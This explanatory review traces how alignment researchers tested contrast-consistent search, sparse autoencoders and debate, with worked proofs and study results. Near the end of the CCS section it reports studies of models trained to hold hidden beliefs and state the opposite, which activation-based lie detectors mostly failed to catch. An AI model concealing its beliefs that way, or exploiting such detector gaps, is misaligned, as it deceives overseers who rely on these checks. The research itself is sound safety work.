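# How quickly concentrated research confirmed or refuted alignment methods

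## What counts as settling a claim about an alignment method

AI alignment research develops methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend and for checking whether they do. A new method usually starts with one paper that reports promising results on a few models. If the idea is attractive, many researchers take it up at the same time, some to extend it and others to test whether it works. This concentration should expose mistakes sooner, though some effort is duplicated. Testing whether it does requires finding out how long researchers took to settle particular claims about particular methods.

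Three well-known alignment methods have very different histories. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a language model's knowledge in its internal state, appeared in late 2022 and drew a strong published refutation about a year later. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal state into readable pieces, became popular from 2023 and did poorly in several tests about a year and a half later. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, dates from 2018, and researchers were still testing its basic promise in 2026. A good part of the apparent difference in speed between CCS and debate comes from what "settled" means for each method.

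### The three methods

CCS and SAEs both work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Activations are like the readings from several hundred sensors in a bakery oven during one bake. A linear probe is a rule that gives each sensor a weight, adds up the weighted readings, and calls the loaf burnt if the total passes a threshold. The baker fits this rule using a few hundred loaves that he has tasted and marked as burnt or fine. A baseline is the simpler or existing method that the probe must beat to be worth using, such as looking through the oven door.

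Simple methods can be hard to beat. In Anthropic's work on detecting lies by language models, asking a model whether its own statements were truthful scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's best technique scored 0.88.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds a probe without being told which answers are correct. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave a model each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No", and recorded the activations both times. They then searched for a probe that is confident about each pair and also consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Such a probe is useful because a model may output something false, such as a common human misconception, while its activations still carry the right answer. Averaged over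 ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the model's own answers (after a correction for favouring one label) and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. CCS still needs some human preparation because it requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units from a large set. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for one concept. In the bakery example, an SAE would replace several hundred readings with a short note such as "left fan stuck, door opened twice." An ordinary probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and can label, but an SAE might find concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith, Rajamanoharan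 and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind describe the ambitious version of this hope as finding a canonical set of true concepts inside the model. They also note that this is hard to check because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with.

In debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The method doesn't require access to the systems' activations. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge reliably alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opposing argument.

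### Four kinds of claim

"Does this method work?" is too vague a question for anyone to say when it was settled. Researchers make at least four kinds of claim about a method, and evidence against one does not always count against the others.

An existence claim is a claim that a method does something at all. For CCS, the claim is that activations can be used, without labels, to sort true answers from false ones better than chance. This has mostly held up. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, compared CCS probes with random, untrained probes, and CCS did better, though by less than the original numbers had led people to expect. Existence claims are weak, but they are quick to check because anyone with the code can run the method.

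An explanation claim is that a method produces its results for the stated reason. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has a consistency structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share, so a search for consistency should find truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed this inference in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS objective as well as knowledge does, and they showed that CCS probes detected irrelevant features planted in the text. In their account, CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They allow that this feature could be knowledge, so the method can score well even if the explanation is wrong.

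A method can score well for the wrong reason, so the explanation for its scores matters too. Suppose a baker tests a rule for detecting burnt loaves on a sample where all the burnt ones came out on Tuesdays, when the kitchen is colder. The rule may be responding to the room's temperature, in which case it will work only until the weather changes. The baker can check the rule by tasting another loaf, but CCS was meant to work where nobody can check the answer, so trusting it there depends mostly on the explanation.

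A comparison claim is a claim that a method beats the alternatives. Smith and colleagues tested one for SAEs on a downstream task, meaning a task that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) absent from the training data. The team thought that a probe built on a few SAE latents might do better on these out-of-distribution requests, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. It did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. The team did find their SAEs useful for spotting accidental formatting differences in their own datasets, and they say that losing this comparison does not make SAEs useless.

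The last type is the scaling claim, that a method will keep working on more capable systems. Debate is the clearest case, since its purpose is to supervise systems that outperform their judges. Researchers have to test it with stand-ins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong language model argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, with human non-experts and weaker models as judges. The people judged more accurately after a debate than before it, while the results for weaker models were mixed. The experiment can't show how well the gap between a 2026 model and a layperson represents the gap between a person and a much more capable later system, so that remains a matter of judgement.

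In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post to the CCS paper, Burns also argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover superhuman beliefs from a model. No experiment on the models of 2022 could confirm that, but the refutation of the explanation removed much of the reason to expect it.

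The three timelines measure different things. The one-year figure for CCS is mainly for an explanation claim, the year and a half for SAEs is for comparison claims, and the eight years for debate is for a scaling claim that depends on some unfinished comparisons. The figures could differ this much even if researchers were equally diligent about all three methods.

### Four dates that can stop the clock

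How long it takes to settle a claim about even a single method depends on which event counts as settling it. The earliest is the first public objection, when someone states a reason to doubt the claim. The second is the first controlled test, an experiment with a comparison that could have shown that the method failed. The third is independent agreement, when a separate group reaches the same conclusion through its own experiments or proofs. The fourth is a change of practice, when researchers stop using the method for its original purpose or change how they evaluate it.

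Objections to CCS came well before the first controlled test. Critics posted them while the paper was still a recent preprint, so probably within weeks. They said a gain of four percentage points was small, and they doubted that a feature that behaves like truth must be the model's own knowledge, because language models readily play roles. The first controlled test was probably Roger's, in March 2023, about three months after the paper.

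Independent agreement took longer, and its date depends on what the groups have to agree about. On 30 June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS and a rival method that uses labels both failed to generalise in very basic ways. On 5 August, Angsten and Hays added in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that all the original experiments had used training sets balanced between the two correct answers, and that CCS performs worse when they are unbalanced. The claim that CCS is not a reliable truth detector could therefore be considered settled after seven or eight months. The stated explanation was not formally refuted until Farquhar and colleagues published in December, at about twelve months.

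Practice has only partly changed. Schouten and Bloem (2025) reworked CCS into a form that has an exact solution and performs about as well as the original. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, still includes CCS among its detectors, trained on the original objective. Its implementation uses labelled examples to decide which end of the probe's scale means "false", so the method is not fully label-free there. Inclusion in a benchmark is also weak evidence that researchers believe in a method, because benchmarks need familiar methods as baselines. Even so, if settling the claim required CCS to disappear from use, it would still be unsettled after three and a half years. Measuring to the other dates gives a few weeks, three months, or between seven months and a year.

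The first objection is a poor endpoint because nearly every new method attracts doubts, including the ones that turn out well. A change in practice is also unreliable, because researchers drop sound methods when fashions change. For SAEs, practice also changed unevenly. Smith and colleagues announced in the same document as their negative result that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Others continued and adopted the critics' tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests new SAEs on 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' 2025 study, which was one of the main negative results. A verdict should be a public result that gives informed researchers good reason to accept or reject a stated claim, and independent agreement comes closest to that. The first controlled test then gives a lower bound on the time to a verdict.

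The choice of start date may also be misleading. Work on debate is usually counted from 2018, but the initial experiments that Carro and colleagues list in their review of earlier work date from 2022. Counting from then, the method has had about four years of testing, after four years in which it was mostly a proposal.

### What makes a verdict decisive

Researchers can agree on a verdict that deserves little confidence. The first requirement for a reliable verdict is a precisely stated claim. Burns had suggested that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so little extra information would be needed to identify its actual beliefs. Roger found more than 20 probes with similar accuracy, each reading a direction in the activations at right angles to all the others, and saw this as a problem for the idea. Burns replied that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely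 good direction. Both positions are defensible, because nobody had specified how many features counted as "few" or when two directions count as the same feature. The CCS objective, by contrast, is a formula, so Farquhar and colleagues could prove things about it.

A decisive verdict also requires a fair comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses a case from Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes that pooled SAE latents across a whole text seemed to have an advantage, but the advantage shrank when the ordinary probe could pool information too. According to the survey, positive and negative SAE results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their classifiers, baselines and methods of extracting activations. To make their own comparison fairer, Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat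 data, in case the originals had missed features specific to chat, but this closed only about half the gap. They also concede a small bias in favor of the ordinary probes, because they had used SAEs to clean the data, which may have spared those probes some mistakes.

Beating a baseline shows only that a method does better than the baseline, and the two may still fail at the same task. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts.

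Replication also helps settle a claim. Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. They also gave weight to negative results from other groups' parallel projects on other kinds of probing, on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and on steering (changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output). These are different tasks, so they don't replicate one result, but they make it harder to blame a single badly chosen test. For a narrower claim, such as the one about harmful requests, another team would ideally repeat the same comparison on other models.

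Finally, the verdict has to survive attempts to overturn it. In the same month as the refutation of CCS, Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts and then probed their activations. Probes trained with and without labels generalised well from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful cases to untruthful ones. These results do not affect the proofs about the CCS objective, but they are evidence against the broader claim that unsupervised probes cannot find knowledge at all.

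Challenges to a result sometimes lead to changes in the data behind it. After a reader questioned some results in a post about a debate study, Kenton, a co-author of the study, thanked him for prompting a search for bugs, and the authors replaced the affected plots. Anyone who judged the study by the first version would have relied partly on the original plots.

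## Proofs and counterexamples against contrast-consistent search

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues requires only school algebra. It helps to see the whole method first, because the CCS formula is one of several steps, and critics found that another step accounted for most of the method's performance.

### How the method works

The two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", form a contrast pair, written x+ and x−. The researchers record the network's activations at the end of each text, usually in the last layer.

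The activations for x+ and x− differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues want only the difference in truth, so they try to remove the effect of the answer word by normalising the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, then do the same for the "No" texts. This should remove anything that all the "Yes" texts share, including the effect of the word itself.

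A linear probe then squeezes its weighted total of the normalised activations into a number p between 0 and 1. This number should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the other term rewards confidence and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe could minimize the confidence term alone by giving 0 to every text, but the consistency term rules this out. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

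To answer a question, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine whether "above 0.5" means yes or no. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, which used a little information from the labels. They suggested that questions joined by "and" could identify the correct reading without labels. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

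The average gain of four percentage points was over zero-shot prompting, which is asking the model the question without worked examples. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, prompting scored 90.5% and CCS 77.6%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

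Burns and colleagues also ran a test closer to the purpose of the method. They started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to tempt the model into continuing with wrong answers. Prompting accuracy on the model UnifiedQA dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with CCS reading knowledge that the model does not output. But UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models whose answers got much worse, and Huben (2022) pointed out in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that a test that misleads only one model can't establish much about robustness.

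### The theorem on four questions

The arbitrary feature in the theorem can be any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. Then set p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h.

Suppose h is 1 when the question contains the letter "m":

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
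| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is Tripoli a city in Libya? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is Rome a country? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

In every row the two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller of the two is always zero, so the confidence term is zero as well. The probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it is wrong about Tripoli and Rome. A probe that answered all four questions correctly would also have a loss of zero, so training would not favour it.

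The result is less surprising given that the loss depends only on whether the two answers to each question are consistent with each other, not on how they relate to the answers to other questions or to any fact.

Because a real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general version that covers any probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the proof replaces both of the probe's numbers with one minus the number, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum is still off from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term stays the same. They first had to make the confidence term symmetrical, because the original formula rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. With that small correction, the whole loss is unchanged. Every possible set of answers therefore has a probe with exactly the same loss as the original,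 and there are 16 such sets for four questions and 2 to the power of 1,000 for a thousand questions.

### From possible probes to probes that training finds

These probes exist as mathematical functions, but CCS trains a linear probe, which can use only information that the activations contain in a suitable form. It therefore cannot produce most of the 2^1,000 sets of answers, and it may well be unable to detect whether a question contains an "m". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the probe found by training depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure, and that nobody has a good argument that these favour knowledge. A defender of CCS could still hope that truth happens to be the easiest feature to find.

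Another reason to doubt that the theorem matters in practice is that the probe has to give x+ and x− opposite scores, while an irrelevant property of the question is the same in both. To track such a property, the probe needs something in the activations that changes with the answer word, such as whether "Yes" occurs together with the property. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how activations could come to contain this. There is some evidence that language models represent combinations of two features, such as "exactly one of these is present", as separate directions in their activations. An irrelevant word could then combine with "Yes" and "No" to produce a difference between x+ and x−, and the standard normalisation would remove only the average of that difference.

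Farquhar and colleagues tested the question experimentally on three of the original datasets: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ questions about a passage, and DBpedia texts sorted by topic. They used three models: T5-11B from the original study, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the much larger Chinchilla-70B. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that need no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starting points.

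The simplest experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, with the extra words. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes split into two groups depending on their starting point, and a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

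Real data rarely end in "Banana", so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment badly. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion in several ways.

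A third experiment, on DBpedia topics, made Alice's view more subtle. Worked examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except about companies, which she refused to name because she was an anti-capitalist. She gave no opinion on the text that the probe had to classify. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly got the companies right. The pattern did not appear on the other two models. Accuracy was high throughout on T5-FLAN-XXL, and the probes on T5-11B seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company.

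Farquhar and colleagues also tested ordinary changes to the prompt's wording, without planting a feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included an instruction to read the question literally, with or without a mention of a fictional Professor Smith. The other models showed less systematic differences. If the probes had found the model's knowledge, this instruction should have made little difference.

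The experiments with random words and stated opinions show that the problem described by the theorem also occurs in practice. For Chinchilla and T5-11B, training does find irrelevant features when they are prominent enough. One clear case is enough to refute a guarantee, but the experiments don't show how often this would happen with unaltered data, and the company result depends too much on the model to be strong evidence. The experiments also don't prove that any probe read a character's beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that a probe that seems to predict Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one at the end.

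### What critics had established before December

Several people had reached parts of this conclusion earlier in 2023. Roger's March post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, is best known for its random probes, which reached 75% accuracy on some easy datasets because of the rule that keeps the better of the two readings. Burns replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95% would still cut errors by a factor of five. The post's more damaging finding was that CCS probes were sometimes inconsistent on questions outside the training set. They confidently rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and so had a higher loss than a probe that gives 0.4 to every text, whose loss is 0.2. Their answers were often correct anyway, so their accuracy could hardly have come from consistency. Burns replied that he thought of CCS mainly as a way to find accurate clusters and cared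 more about accuracy than loss.

Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes. This counted in the method's favour, because it meant CCS was not just picking up a different quirk in each dataset. He concluded that CCS had found a shared feature, but that nobody knew whether the feature corresponded to the model's beliefs.

In May 2023, Emmons concluded in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* that CCS owed nearly all its accuracy to its contrast pairs. He drew on results in the original CCS paper, which had compared the CCS loss with simpler alternatives. Applied to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair, PCA scored 69.2% and a related clustering method 69.8%, which is 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Emmons suggested that even the small remaining gap might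 come from an adjustable threshold that only CCS had. He would have started from PCA himself.

He added a piece of algebra, which he credited to Nora Belrose, that complicates this conclusion. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. After normalisation both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

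where E stands for the average over all pairs. The squares are large when scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term helps when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance, so it rewards something close to what the CCS loss rewards. Farquhar and colleagues found later that PCA and CCS give similar answers and took this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, since PCA, in their words, "ignores it entirely". Emmons's algebra suggests a different reading, in which PCA includes a version of the condition already. Either way the special loss is unnecessary. A later reviewer of the post wrote that it did more than any other to reduce their excitement about CCS, because most of their hope had been in the loss function.

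Levinstein and Herrmann's paper came out at the end of June. Its best-known numbers are for probes trained with labels on LLaMA 30b, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, rather than for CCS. At the best layer, the probes were 82.6% accurate on simple scientific facts. The same probes were only 40.8% accurate on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and hypothesizes that the choice of language model matters more than the probe.

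Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS probes sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They also argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, since other features are consistent too. The December paper made the same central point about six months later and added a theorem. In November, Fry, Fallows and colleagues reported tentative evidence in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that a different loss function did better than the original. Their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which is another reason not to read p as a probability.

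The practical case against CCS was already strong by the autumn, and the December paper added two things to it. It replaced an argument about what consistency probably could not do with a proof that anyone can check in a few minutes. Earlier critics had also mostly shown that something was wrong, whereas Farquhar and colleagues planted features of their own and could therefore tell what a failed probe had learned instead of truth.

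### Repairs and successors

Laurito and colleagues explained how irrelevant features get into contrast pairs. They also proposed the most direct reply, a better normalisation to remove those features. They first average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Every pair has one "Yes" and one "No", and one true text and one false one, so these differences should cancel, leaving what the texts share, such as "Banana". An algorithm then clusters similar pairs, and the researchers normalise the "Yes" and "No" halves separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, all the "Yes" texts share the combination of "Yes" and "Banana", so subtracting their average removes it.

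This raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81% for Mistral-7B on film reviews with random words. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%.

The same experiments partly replicated the December results. Random words disrupted the standard method on other models too. Alice's opinion had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B only a few CCS probes learned her opinion, although most did no better than chance on the reviews. A follow-up experiment on DBpedia did not replicate at all, as both the standard and the repaired version of CCS scored well on three models. These results do not affect the theorem, but they suggest that the experiments on Chinchilla show the problem at its worst.

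Better normalisation can remove a distraction, but it cannot solve the harder problem of separating what a model knows from what a character simulated by the model would know. Laurito and colleagues tested this with the Professor Smith prompt and another set of questions designed to mislead. CCS with the better normalisation scored 65% with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor, almost the same as without it. They say that their method does not address this issue.

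*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the original CCS loss with a problem that has an exact solution. This should at least end the dependence on random starting points, which led probes in the banana experiment to different results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-authored, does not use probes. The method searches for a complete set of true and false labels for a dataset that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. It then trains the model on these labels. The proof about CCS does not carry over to this method, because predicting labels from one another connects different questions, which the CCS loss never did. On several tasks the results matched training on correct labels.

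Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues soon challenged this method as Emmons had challenged CCS. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, they compared it with simpler procedures. In one, the model labels some examples, receives those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. The resulting labels were about as accurate as the original method's and took far fewer resources to produce.

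In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, reported a broader test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual datasets are too easy for label-free methods because truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, PCA, the repeated-labelling procedure and a probe trained with labels on easier questions. The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

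Their most informative dataset contains public statements checked by the website PolitiFact, with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, although the researchers had not inserted a distracting feature as they had in the banana and Alice experiments. Prominent features other than truth therefore occur in ordinary text, and people supervising a model on questions they can't answer themselves would have trouble noticing them.

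The other tests used training sets made up almost entirely of safe computer commands, and a mixture of maths problems and political value judgements. A good method should be unsure about the value judgements. Every existing method did significantly worse than on the easier datasets. Combining several label-free predictors, or mixing them with training on easy labelled questions, helped only sometimes. As of early 2026, no label-free method the team tried was dependable under conditions like those of real use.

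### The claim that failed and the claim that survived

For the CCS loss, the theorem refutes the claim that consistency between a statement and its negation is enough to identify a model's knowledge. Later experiments have given no reason to revive the claim. Whether a richer form of consistency could succeed is still open. Farquhar and colleagues have not proved that it would fail, but they reasonably expect it to, because a capable model can simulate many people, and a simulated person's beliefs would also be consistent. They also doubt that truth-like features are as few as Burns had hoped, since the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting internet text.

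The idea that activations carry information about truth has not been refuted, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the critics. In the banana experiment, a plot of the activations still showed a separation between positive and negative reviews, though it was less prominent than the separation by added words. Roger found a single direction whose removal reduced both CCS and probes trained with labels to chance, which indicates that the activations had contained truth-related information. Mallen and Belrose could detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth by looking for unusual activations, without labelled examples of it doing so.

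A model can contain information about what is true without knowing or believing it. Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, and Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that this gap can have explanations other than the model knowing better and lying.

The surviving claim looks narrower after tests in 2026. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Detectors that had worked when a prompt told a model to lie, including two kinds of activation probe, did much worse on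 these models. Some signal remained, but Cooney concludes it is too weak to support confident claims about what a model believes.

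## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simple baselines

Researchers mainly hoped that SAE latents would help people do useful things with language models. They tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks. Between October 2024 and March 2025, SAEs did badly in comparisons on unlearning, steering and probing, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Later replies have partly restored the case for using SAEs for steering.

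### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns activations into latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into activations. In slightly simplified notation, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write them as:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the list of activations at one token (a word or part of a word), z is the list of latent strengths, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training sets W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. The function σ changes every latent below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, x has about 3,500 numbers. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, z has between 16,000 and a million. Each latent's row in W₂ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active.

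Training makes this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the number of active latents multiplied by λ, a constant that the researchers choose. A larger λ produces an SAE with fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, and an SAE has latents A, B and C with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. It can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) perfectly with A at 3 and B at 4, which gives a loss of 2λ, or with C alone at 5, which gives a loss of λ. If the activations are (3, 5), C alone at 5.8 gives (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. When λ is 0.5, the total loss is 0.86, compared with 1 for the perfect reconstruction from A and B, so the SAE gets a lower loss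 by discarding some information.

Researchers took a good reconstruction from few latents as a sign of success because of a theory about how networks store concepts. A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has activations, so each activation probably helps represent many concepts. But any one text involves only a few concepts. If the theory is right, a short list of directions that reconstructs the activations should be a list of the concepts in the text.

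This gave researchers something to measure when they had no list of true concepts to check against. They could compute reconstruction error and the number of active latents automatically for any model, and they competed on those numbers in many papers on new SAE designs. But the loss would favour C in the example whether or not C meant anything to a person. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better with the same number of active latents, but they were only slightly better for probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

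### Probing with few, unbalanced or wrong examples

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on probing because people already use probes and because, like the Google DeepMind team, they hoped that a probe on a few latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns. An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights, so the risk of picking up such patterns is high when examples are few or mislabelled.

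They collected 113 datasets of yes-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. To build each SAE probe, they ran the activations at the last token through the encoder. They then picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a simple classifier to them. Five baselines used the raw activations instead, including an ordinary linear probe, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

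Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the "quiver of arrows" to measure what a practitioner gains from having SAEs. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that scored best on validation data, which they had kept out of training, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with the SAE probes added to the candidates. The gain is the difference between the two test scores. Counting how often the SAE probe won would not show whether SAEs are worth having, since a practitioner doesn't know beforehand which method will win.

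The gain can be negative. In this invented example, a practitioner has an ordinary probe and an SAE probe for four tasks:

| Task | Ordinary probe, validation | SAE probe, validation | Choice | Ordinary probe, test | SAE probe, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.86 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.91 | SAE | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.89 | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.88 | SAE | 0.84 | 0.86 |

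With only the ordinary probe, the average test score is 0.8875. With both probes available, it is 0.885. The SAE probe is better on task D, but on task B it was chosen only because it did well on the validation data by chance, and that mistake lowers the average more than the gain on D raises it. A researcher who took the better test score for each task would get 0.8925 and conclude that SAEs help. That procedure can never show that a new method does harm, because it discards the new method's score whenever that score is lower.

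The real results resembled the example. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit under these standard conditions, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
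- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They tested probes on systematically different data, for instance by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

When data were scarce or unbalanced, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but they did not improve results on average. When labels were wrong or the data had changed, validation scores predict test scores poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The ordinary probe did better on average in both cases.

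In one failure, a single latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, where 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it represented some English words rather than the idea of a living room.

### How a favourable result became a negative one

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favourable version, in which SAE probes seemed useful for scarce or mislabelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that their early wins on very noisy datasets came from taking the best test score, as the careless researcher does in the example above. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better, and they concluded that their earlier wins were probably luck.

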